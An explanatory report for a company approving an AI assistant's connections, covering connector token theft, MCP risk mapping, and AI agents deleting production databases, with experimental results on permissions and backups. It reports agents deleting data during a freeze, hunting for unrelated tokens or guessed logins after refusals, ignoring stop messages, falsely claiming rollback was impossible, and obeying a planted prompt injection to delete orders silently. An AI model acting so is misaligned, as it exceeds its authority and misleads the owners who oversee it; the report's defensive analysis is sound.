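| 12 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential |
| 13–16 | The attacker studies how the data is organised and how much there is |
| 17 | The attacker copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job to hide it |
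| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Similarly, if bookshops paste passwords into the distributor's tickets, a thief who copies the tickets may be able to log in to the bookshops' accounts.

Salesloft first said the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token in Drift as compromised. After a theft like this, a customer should revoke all the tokens the supplier holds without waiting to learn which ones were stolen.

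The same kind of attack succeeded again in June 2026. Intruders got into the systems that Klue, a market-research platform, used to connect to its customers' software, and from there reached sales data in Salesforce and other platforms (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). At least five cybersecurity companies confirmed that the breach had affected them (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*), so knowing about this kind of attack evidently did not protect them.

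SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift and Klue thefts, and another through the software company Gainsight, to the criminal group ShinyHunters. None of the thefts required a flaw in Salesforce. The activity looked normal because the tokens were genuine. Microsoft has since added tools to detect suspicious behaviour by connected applications.

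In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that attackers were stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models on someone else's account. An inventory of tokens should therefore include tokens for the company's AI accounts as well as those that open company data.

### Who can fix which risk

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has one for the top ten MCP risks. Krakauer and Schaad worked out whether each risk is best addressed in the connector or in the deploying company's own infrastructure, or can be addressed only by changing the protocol. They call the company's part the gateway, a checkpoint between the assistant and its connectors.

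They have high confidence in a control if a test can prove that it works and nobody can get round it without finding a bug. They have medium confidence if it works within the connector but misses threats from outside the connector, and low confidence if it depends on filtering language or on the model behaving predictably. They did not assess clients, so the last column below adds measures for the client and the deploying company, some of which Huang and colleagues recommend.

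| Risk | Where to address it | Confidence | What the client or company can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Connector | High | Company: use short-lived tokens |
| Permissions that grow beyond the task | Connector | High | Company: grant fewer permissions |
| Missing logins or access checks | Connector | High | Company: confirm that calls without a login fail |
| Tampered software components | Connector | Medium | Company: fix the version |
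| Command injection | Connector | Medium | Client: run the connector in isolation |
| Missing logs | Company's gateway | Medium | Client: record every call in full |
| Unapproved connectors | Company's gateway | Medium | Client: refuse connectors not on a list |
| Tool poisoning | Protocol | Low | Client: show full descriptions; company: review them |
| Instructions that divert the assistant from the user's goal | Protocol | Low | Client: ask before risky calls |
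| Planted or excessive data in the context | Protocol | Low | Company: connect fewer systems to each task |

Five of the ten risks depend mainly on the connector's developer, including all three rated high confidence. But that rating means only that a reliable control exists, and a particular supplier may not have applied it. For example, 22 of Lilli's addresses did not require a login, although this is one of the best-understood controls in computing.

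Krakauer and Schaad tried the mapping on one commercial file-transfer connector, in a project they took part in. The connector's check for expired tokens worked as predicted. An attempt to label untrusted text failed because MCP has no means of carrying or recognising such labels. The developers also decided against masking sensitive fields because it would have made the product less useful, and they left gateway controls to their customers. This is only one case, but it gives buyers good reason to ask which controls the supplier expects them to provide.

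### An approval procedure

The distributor can take a new connector through six steps and stop as soon as it fails one.

1. **Source and maintainer.** Find out who publishes the connector, who can release updates and how they report security problems, then get it from the publisher's own page. ShinyHunters also tricked Salesforce users into authorising a malicious version of a data-loading tool, which a check of the publisher could have caught. Ask the supplier for proof that every address requires a login.
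2. **Permissions requested.** Compare them with the task. A parcel connector needs a tracking number, so the distributor should refuse one that asks to read staff mail.
3. **Pinned version.** Record the exact version, turn off automatic updates and have someone follow the supplier's security notices. If the connector runs on the supplier's servers, the customer usually can't fix the version, so the next step has to be continuous.
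4. **Review of descriptions.** Read every tool's description and fields in full. Warning signs include instructions about other tools, requests to hide something from the user, and fields with no clear purpose. Save a copy, and have the harness block the connector if the text changes until someone has read the new version.
5. **Where tokens are stored.** Prefer a connector that keeps its token on the company's own systems. If the supplier has to hold it, make it short-lived and set the receiving system to accept it only from the supplier's network addresses, where the system allows this.
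6. **How access is revoked.** Revoke the token in the receiving system before the connector goes live, and confirm that the connector stops working. Salesloft replaced some of Drift's credentials centrally, but customers who had connected other systems with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

Different steps would have mattered in the four main cases.

| Case | Step | What would probably have changed |
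|---|---|---|
| Drift | Where tokens are stored | The export from Cloudflare came from a rented server, so a token that worked only from Drift's own addresses would have failed there |
| Amazon Q | Pinned version | A two-week wait would have skipped the bad release |
| Lilli | Permissions requested | If the search function could only add rows to one table, the flaw would not have opened the chats or the system prompts |
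| Cathedral | Permissions requested | If the software's access had covered fewer systems, the agents would have got in but reached less |

Quick revocation would not have protected Cloudflare's data, because the notification came six days after the export. Quick revocation matters more when the customer spots the intruder first, as Anthropic says it partly did. Reviewing tool descriptions would not have changed any of the four outcomes, so the evidence for it comes from laboratory tests. It is still worth doing, because a small connector's descriptions take a few minutes to read.

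## Finding the routes to accidental deletion

An assistant can destroy data even when every connector is sound and no outsider is involved. In the best-documented cases, an agent working on an ordinary task chose a destructive step, and a credential it could access let that step run immediately on the live system. Three companies lost production databases this way between July 2025 and April 2026. All three owners feared the data was gone for good but recovered it with their provider's help.

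### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building a web app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes programs from users' descriptions. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. After nine days, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

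SaaStr says the biggest issue was the agent's direct access to the production database. Lemkin's team had assumed that test work and live data were separate, but they shared a single database. The agent ran some queries that returned no results, then ran destructive commands. SaaStr counts eleven earlier warnings in capital letters not to make changes, but these were only text in the conversation and did not prevent the database from accepting the commands.

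The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a University of Alicante blog, says that Replit recovered the data.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. He lost its course platform during a task to move a different website to AWS. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published under the name alexeyondata, is the most detailed by any owner.

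Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month. The agent, Claude Code, had advised keeping them separate.

1. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the live platform and began building a second copy of everything.
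2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent reported that it could not finish the cleanup its first way and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run.
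5. The state file now described the course platform. Terraform deleted the live database, the network and the servers, and the automatic backups went with the database.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion required the later swap of state files. With the state file from step 1, the same command would have removed only what Terraform had just built.

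The AWS control panel showed no backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a copy on its side and restored it about a day after the deletion. A single table held 1,943,200 rows. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* said in its headline that 2.5 years of records "were nuked in an instant", although the article mentions that the data was recovered. Grigorev describes the recovery as complete. If AWS restored the nightly copy from 2 a.m., though, up to 21 hours of students' work could have been missing, a possibility his account doesn't address.

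### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over a day later, before anyone had recovered the data.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. The volume held the live database, and the backups appeared to be gone too.

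*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, agrees about the command and the token. It adds that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. By either account, PocketOS had stored a token with far more authority than its purpose needed.

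Reports conflict about the outcome mainly because they describe different days. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild bookings made after it from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, records "significant data loss". On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data.

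A week after the recovery, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still reported the old backup as the final outcome, while also quoting Railway's statement that it had restored the data. Most likely, the old backup was restored first and the lost data about three days after the deletion. Even so, customers arrived that Saturday to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket.

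### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the fully edited new season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but didn't know of any AI involvement.

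TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) noted that this did not rule out AI, since a person could have been using an AI tool. Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

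TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and the press reports don't explain what the person did. Still, a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources, so this case belongs with human mistakes. It also had the worst outcome of the four. The backup failed and only the raw footage survives, so Mastiff has to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

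### Amazon's outage and a Meta researcher's inbox

The 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business took place in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, fix a problem, and that it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Engineers there normally needed a second person's approval for such a change, but this one went through without it.

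Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had set access controls too broadly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the outage was limited to one region and one service, which shows customers their cloud costs. Both accounts may be right, since the newspaper reported what made the change and Amazon described why the change was possible.

In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger.

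A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older part of the context with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue said the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting mail and continued after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down.

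### Six routes to a deletion

| Route | Case | How it could happen at the book distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Production mistaken for staging | Replit, PocketOS | Someone tests the assistant with a settings file that still contains the live database's address |
| An outdated record of what exists | DataTalks.Club | The assistant removes every customer missing from last year's list of active bookshops |
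| A cleanup request read too broadly | DataTalks.Club | A clerk asks it to remove a duplicate entry for Harbour Books, and it deletes the other shop of that name |
| Deletion used to clear an error | PocketOS, Amazon | An old order blocks an update, so the assistant deletes the order |
| A lost instruction | OpenClaw | "Show me before you change anything" disappears during a long ticket history |
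| A malformed command | Antigravity, below | A deletion meant for one order covers all of them |

The database-software company Prisma describes another case on the first route. An agent was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to production and nothing in the tool checked for that. Table names offer little protection, because a command that deletes the table `orders` looks the same in staging and production, and only the connection differs.

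More than one route can contribute to the same deletion. At DataTalks.Club, the request to remove only the duplicates was reasonable, but the agent exceeded it by running `terraform destroy`, which acts on a whole state file. The result was disastrous because the state file was old and wrong. At PocketOS, the agent was trying to clear an error, which led it to mistake which environment the volume served.

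An instruction that drops out of the model's context is a different problem from one the model fails to follow. Lemkin repeated his warnings many times, but they did not stop the deletion. Yue's warning worked until it was no longer in the context. Repeating an instruction might help keep it in the context, but neither the company nor the user can rely on repetition to make the model follow it.

Malformed commands need no misunderstanding of the task at all. In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, reported that it had wiped an entire drive while clearing one project's temporary files, because the command pointed to the top of the drive instead of the project's folder. Small slips can do this. Suppose the distributor's assistant means to remove one cancelled order:

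`DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_number = 48213`

If a model writes `DELETE FROM orders` but leaves out the `WHERE` clause that should follow, the statement is still valid SQL and deletes every order. Similarly, if the target is a folder called "old orders", the shell command `rm -rf old orders`, written without quotation marks, deletes the folders "old" and "orders" instead.

### What a "confession" is worth

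After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Replit's agent produced text saying that it had "panicked", and SFist (2025) quotes its phrase "catastrophic failure of judgment". Headlines called such replies admissions, and Crane presents his agent's reply as testimony "on the record, in writing".

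The model generates these replies from what is in its context at that point, which includes a log of the commands, the standing instructions and an upset user's question. A fresh copy of the same model, given the same log and question, could write an equally contrite answer without having deleted anything. The reply may describe the log accurately, but it isn't based on any special access to what caused the earlier output. A question that assumes guilt also makes the model more likely to accept blame.

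Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. An owner who believed this might have stopped trying to recover the data.

The rule quoted in the PocketOS agent's confession forbids destructive *git* commands, git being a program that tracks versions of code. The agent had deleted storage through a hosting company's interface, which that rule doesn't mention. Chandler's article describes this as an instruction against destructive commands in general. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules, so the agent may have broken one of those, but the quoted rule doesn't show a violation as clearly as the confession suggests.

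An investigator should work from the recorded tool calls, their timestamps and the provider's logs. The agent's explanation is useful as a list of things to check.

### Who was to blame

People have explained these cases in two ways: the model made a mistake, or the company gave it destructive power without a barrier.

| Case | What the agent did wrong | What made it possible | Missing barrier | Result |
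|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Direct access to live data | A separate test database | Data recovered |
| DataTalks.Club | Destroyed everything in the record, not just duplicates | Rights to delete the whole platform | A person checking the list, protection against deletion | Restored in about a day |
| PocketOS | Deleted live storage to fix a staging problem | An account-wide token in a file | A delay or confirmation | Recovered in about three days |
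| Amazon | Deleted and recreated a live environment | Access broader than intended | A second person's approval | Service back after 13 hours |
| OpenClaw | Deleted mail without approval | Permission to delete mail | Approval that the harness enforces | Unclear |

Every incident in the table can be explained by either the agent's bad choice or the missing barrier. A better choice would have avoided the incident, and with the barrier in place, the same bad choice would have done little lasting harm. The PocketOS case is close to a controlled comparison, because Railway had two routes to the same operation. A mistaken deletion made through the dashboard could be reversed for two days, while one made through the programming interface took effect immediately.

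Besides the missing barriers, the agent's own choices contributed to the deletion. Abdelwahab notes that automated deployment scripts had long relied on Railway's interface to run whatever an authenticated caller requested. A script with an all-powerful token deletes a volume only if someone wrote that step into it, whereas PocketOS's agent chose the step itself, then searched for and found the token. Railway's description of an AI that "was granted" full permissions omits that nobody had decided to give the agent the power to delete production.

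The parties tend to explain these incidents in ways that suit their own interests. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames access settings. Railway says that an agent's interpretation of a task can drift, but concedes faults in its own product. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blames Cursor and above all Railway, and says little about PocketOS's decision to keep a powerful token on the machine where the agent worked. Grigorev is the exception, calling the incident "my fault" because he handed over commands that he should have reviewed. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, stresses limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command.

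Crane argues that PocketOS could not have switched to a better model because it already used the best on the market. That is nearly right. Chandler reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's flagship until mid-April, about a week before the deletion. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but a company can't tell from a model's general ability how it will handle a mismatched credential. It can, however, find out in an afternoon what its tokens permit. The second explanation is therefore more useful to someone approving a connection, though the first is also true.

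### People make the same mistakes

Human operators have accidentally deleted data in nearly all of these ways. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a backup database late at night and deleted the data on the live one instead. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. Several of GitLab's backup methods had not been working, and the company lost about six hours of data.

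A month later, an Amazon employee mistyped one value in a routine command and removed far more storage servers than intended, which disrupted much of the web for hours. Amazon changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and could not reduce their number below a safe minimum. Amazon also added a safeguard after the Kiro outage, requiring a second person to review access to production.

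Computers delete quickly whoever gives the command, so the nine seconds at PocketOS are less informative than they sound. Agents are faster than people at getting from the idea to the command, a stage where a person might hesitate, reread a name or ask a colleague. They also issue more commands. If an engineer enters 40 commands a day on live systems and an agent enters 2,000, the agent will cause 50 times as many accidents at the same error rate per command, and ten times as many even if its error rate is a fifth of the engineer's.

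A second risk is that agents keep trying when something blocks them. When a credential failed, the PocketOS agent looked for another one, where many people would have stopped. The DataTalks.Club agent ran into an obstacle during a narrow cleanup and switched to a much broader command. Prisma observes that error messages can encourage this behavior. When its tool refused a risky operation, the error message included the option to force the operation through, and an agent trying to finish without errors would use it. Prisma has since hardened the tool.

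Abdelwahab also claims that a person who realises the mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The OpenClaw case fits this, and the GitLab engineer did stop. But the claim is a hosting company's impression, without figures, and people under pressure also make things worse. At DataTalks.Club, the owner didn't follow the agent's better advice on whether to combine the two systems. We can't tell from these cases, or from the incident counts, whether agents delete more data per task than people do.

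### What the providers changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund, SFist reports. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes this as a test release due to reach all users within weeks, without their having to do anything. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent now sees production data through a read-only copy. This prevents the kind of deletion Lemkin suffered, though very recent changes may take a moment to appear in the copy.

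Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through the programming interface, and added a delay to the deletion of backups. It also said it would reconsider how customers choose a token's level of access. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent bypassed the approved routes by using a token it found on disk, and an MCP server doesn't stop an agent from doing that.

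Delayed deletion is an improvement, but a 48-hour delay can run out over a weekend. If an agent deletes the distributor's database at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday, the delay ends on Sunday evening. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, so someone has to monitor that mailbox.

The delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon kept repeating the command because Railway reported success while the volume remained visible, so the deletions seemed to do nothing. An agent in the same position might look for another way to delete the volume, so Railway should report the deletion as pending.

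Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the PocketOS recovery. Chandler writes that none of the changes Grigorev made concerned the agent, but Grigorev says Claude Code can no longer run Terraform commands or write files in that work. It prepares a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself.

### Questions for the distributor

The distributor's support assistant has a password that lets it change every table in the orders database, so it could accidentally delete data through most of these routes. The owner of the connection can use the following questions to look for them, and should run the practical tests on staging, with credentials that don't work in production.

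1. **What credentials could the assistant find?** Search the machine it runs on, including old settings files and scripts, for tokens and passwords. Count each one as part of the assistant's authority, whatever its original purpose.
2. **How would it know that it is in production?** Check which database each settings file points to, and whether one password opens both staging and production.
3. **What disappears along with the thing deleted?** Ask the database's provider whether deleting it also deletes its backups, and whether the provider keeps another copy that customers can't see.
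4. **Which list decides what is unwanted?** For every cleanup task, find the record that the assistant compares against, its date, and who would notice if an old version replaced it.
5. **How wide is the command that carries out a narrow request?** Ask the assistant to remove one dummy order, then read the statement it produces and count the rows it would affect.
6. **What does it do after a refusal?** Give it a task that needs a permission it lacks. See whether it reports the problem, or tries another tool or credential.
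7. **Does "ask me first" survive a long task?** Put the instruction at the start, add enough ticket history to trigger compaction, and then request a change. If the harness doesn't enforce the approval, treat it as absent even if the test goes well.
8. **Who can stop it, and from where?** A clerk who sees it deleting tickets needs a way to cut off its access that doesn't depend on the model obeying a message. Try this from a phone.
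9. **How long does an undo last?** Compare the period with the longest time the office is closed, including Christmas, and find out whose mailbox receives the warning.

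## Setting database permissions and backups

A company can choose which operations its database accepts from an AI agent, and can keep backups where the agent can't reach them, whichever model the agent runs on. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much these choices help. Restricting the agent's account protected original data only if the restriction blocked the specific operation that would have destroyed the data. Basic backups, set up as the database makers recommend, reversed every loss of protected data in the scripted tests.

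### The commands that destroy data

A relational database keeps its data in tables. In the book distributor's `orders` table, each row is one order. Four SQL commands can destroy this data.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| UPDATE | Overwrites values in the rows that match a condition, or in every row if there is no condition |
| DELETE | Removes the rows that match a condition, or every row if there is no condition |
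| TRUNCATE | Empties the whole table at once |
| DROP | Removes the table itself, along with its contents |

An account may have permission to run DELETE but not TRUNCATE or DROP, although a DELETE without a condition also empties the table.

A transaction groups several statements so that the database applies all of them or none. Until the software commits a transaction, it can cancel the changes by rolling back. Kaya and colleagues tested whether a rollback would restore a dropped table. It did on PostgreSQL and SQLite. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before a DROP, so the rollback did not restore the table. Once a mistake was committed, none of the four databases could undo it without a backup.

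### How the experiment worked

The experiment had two layers. In the scripted layer, a program ran 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, with no AI model involved. It repeated them under different permissions, with and without a backup, and then tried to recover the data.

In the agent layer, six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. Some of the systems use SQL tables. Others include Valkey, which keeps data in memory, and Kafka, which stores streams of messages in "topics". The agents worked for an invented shop with production and staging data. Most tasks contained a hazard that the request didn't mention. For example, one task asked the agent to free up disk space, and another to fix a failing revenue report. Four routine tasks, such as marking one order as shipped, served as a comparison.

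The researchers marked every fiftieth production record as protected. After each trial they compared the database with its earlier state, so the score didn't depend on the agent's account. A trial counted as a permanent loss if protected records were missing or wrongly altered and the database's own undo features could not restore them.

They compared three ways of limiting the agent:

- **Default account.** The agent used the account from the maker's quickstart guide, which usually has full rights.
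- **Least privilege.** The agent could read and change data, but in most systems it could not drop or truncate tables. The researchers followed each maker's documentation where it gave a recipe.
- **Denylist.** The agent had the default account, but a filter refused commands that matched a list of forbidden patterns. Only the scripted layer tested this.

### What permissions and filters stopped in the scripted tests

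The table covers PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB but not SQLite, which has no user accounts to restrict. Each case is one mistake, made on one database under the default account, that permanently destroyed protected rows. The denylist is the stronger of the two the researchers wrote.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by denylist | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
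| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Commands written to get past the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
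| Dropping a table inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 | 41 |

The denylist stopped more cases than least privilege did, but the comparison favours the denylist because the same people wrote it and the list of mistakes in the same week. One of its rules forbids an UPDATE without a condition, and all six mass updates in the test lacked one. It also stopped the three cases that used a found credential, but it did so by recognising the word DROP and didn't detect the use of the credential.

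Least privilege had its own advantage with changes to database structure, because the researchers defined the restricted account as unable to make them. The totals also depend on how many mistakes of each kind the researchers chose to include, so the totals can't be used to predict what share of real accidents either measure would stop.

Neither the account's permissions nor the filter stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production, because the command was an ordinary deletion that both allowed. Only an account without access to production would have prevented it.

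A filter that reads commands can also miss the extra changes that database triggers make automatically when a command runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes PostgreSQL tests in which a trigger altered extra data while the submitted command stayed the same, so a rule that inspected only the command could not detect the extra change. Before saving the resulting data, the alternative in that paper compares it with what someone approved. A company can build a simple version by making the change inside a transaction, counting the affected rows in each table, and rolling back if a count is higher than expected.

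### Why least privilege often failed to protect original data

In the agent layer, the researchers placed a backup copy of the orders table in production, next to the original. The first two columns of figures below count any loss of protected rows, including rows in that copy, while the last two exclude the copy. Each figure is the share of about 432 trials that ended in permanent loss.

| Database | Any loss, default account | Any loss, least privilege | Original rows, default account | Original rows, least privilege |
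|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not tested | 6.2% | Not tested |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |

On PostgreSQL, least privilege seems to cut losses by more than half, mainly by stopping agents from dropping the backup copy. Agents still lost original orders as often as before. The restricted account couldn't run DROP or TRUNCATE, but it could still run DELETE and UPDATE, which caused most of the loss of original rows.

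When the database refused a command, some agents used a different one to delete data. In 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent tried to truncate or drop a table, was refused, and then removed rows from the same table with DELETE.

The restricted accounts on Valkey and Kafka blocked the operations that had destroyed data. Nearly all the original data lost on Valkey had been deleted by "flush" commands, which empty a whole database, and the restricted account could not run them. Kafka's restricted account could not delete topics or the records in them. With these accounts, neither system lost any original protected data in 432 trials.

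Losses in Valkey under the default account were high partly because the researchers had set every connection to open in the production database, so an agent had to switch databases before working in staging. In 23 of the 57 trials with a loss, the agent didn't switch, and a flush meant for staging emptied production. A company can avoid this by not making production the default database for new connections.

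The results suggest that an agent that never needs to delete rows should not have permission to delete them, even if the maker's standard recipe grants it. But blocking DELETE is not enough if the agent can still overwrite data. On OpenSearch, some agents that tried to delete cancelled orders instead marked them as deleted or removed fields from them, which the restricted account allowed.

Least-privilege accounts did little to hinder routine work on the systems where the experiment could measure the effect. On PostgreSQL, agents completed 94 percent of routine tasks with either the default or the least-privilege account. The largest drop was 9 percentage points, on Cassandra, and none of the drops was statistically clear. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, agents completed only 8 to 26 percent of routine tasks even with the default account, so a drop there would have been hard to detect.

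The rate of permanent loss depended heavily on the kind of task. Under the default account, 49 percent of the trials that asked the agent to tidy up production ended in permanent loss, as did 35 percent of those about disk space. The four routine tasks together had 2 such losses in 1,296 trials, one of which was probably due to a fault in the test equipment. The measure misses some damage, however. In a third of the Valkey trials that asked the agent to remove a few customers from staging, it removed customers from production, but these deletions weren't counted because none of the customers were protected records.

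Agents also respected a change freeze in all 612 trials that included one, unlike the Replit agent that deleted SaaStr's database. The test was much easier, because the agent only had to count cancelled orders and encountered no obstacles.

### Instructions and credentials inside the data

In one task, agents had to summarize recent support notes. One note contained a prompt injection, an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. Among agents that read the note, 35 percent obeyed it on ClickHouse, 38 percent on MySQL, 43 percent on PostgreSQL and 48 percent on SQLite. On the other systems, agents rarely managed to retrieve the note.

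Least privilege did not reduce these losses on PostgreSQL, where the note led to lost orders in 11 trials under each account. Those 11 were about half of the PostgreSQL trials that lost original rows. An account without permission to delete or update orders would have prevented the damage even if the model had followed the note.

The researchers also planted an administrator's credential in a table that the restricted account could read. The credential appeared in the output of 106 of the 4,032 restricted trials, and the agent used it in 24 of those. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounted for 20 of the 24. In 18 cases, the agent was trying to make a structural change that was part of the task but that the restricted account could not make. Two of the 24 trials ended in permanent data loss.

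In the one task designed to test this, no agent found the credential in 288 trials, but in 127 of them the agent tried to log in under other identities it had guessed. The database refused every attempt. A restricted account therefore offers little protection if the agent can read a stronger credential or if default administrator passwords still work.

### Recovering the data

Without preparation, most of the scripted mistakes destroyed protected rows for good. With the backup that each maker's documentation describes, none did.

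| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without preparation | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, the backup is a full copy of the data plus a log of every change since. To recover, an administrator restores the copy and replays the log up to the moment before the mistake. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't archive this log and MariaDB doesn't keep one. MySQL keeps one, but it is of limited use without a copy to start from. The SQLite backup was only a copy of the file, so a restore would lose everything entered after the copy was made.

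The recipes worked in these tests, but the conditions were easy. The researchers took each backup just after loading the data, and nobody made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, if the mistake had created a new administrator account, that account remained after the restore because the backup covered only the shop's own databases. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake on those systems should check the list of accounts separately.

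Cassandra and ClickHouse could undo some damage without any preparation. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it truncates or drops a table, and these snapshots reversed the loss in 82 of 83 trials. The exception was an UPDATE, which doesn't trigger a snapshot. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, but it can't undo TRUNCATE or row deletions, and the loss was permanent in 33 of 83 trials. These recovery tests were added after the first results, and they ran within seconds of each mistake. If an agent drops a ClickHouse table overnight, the eight minutes will pass before anyone notices.

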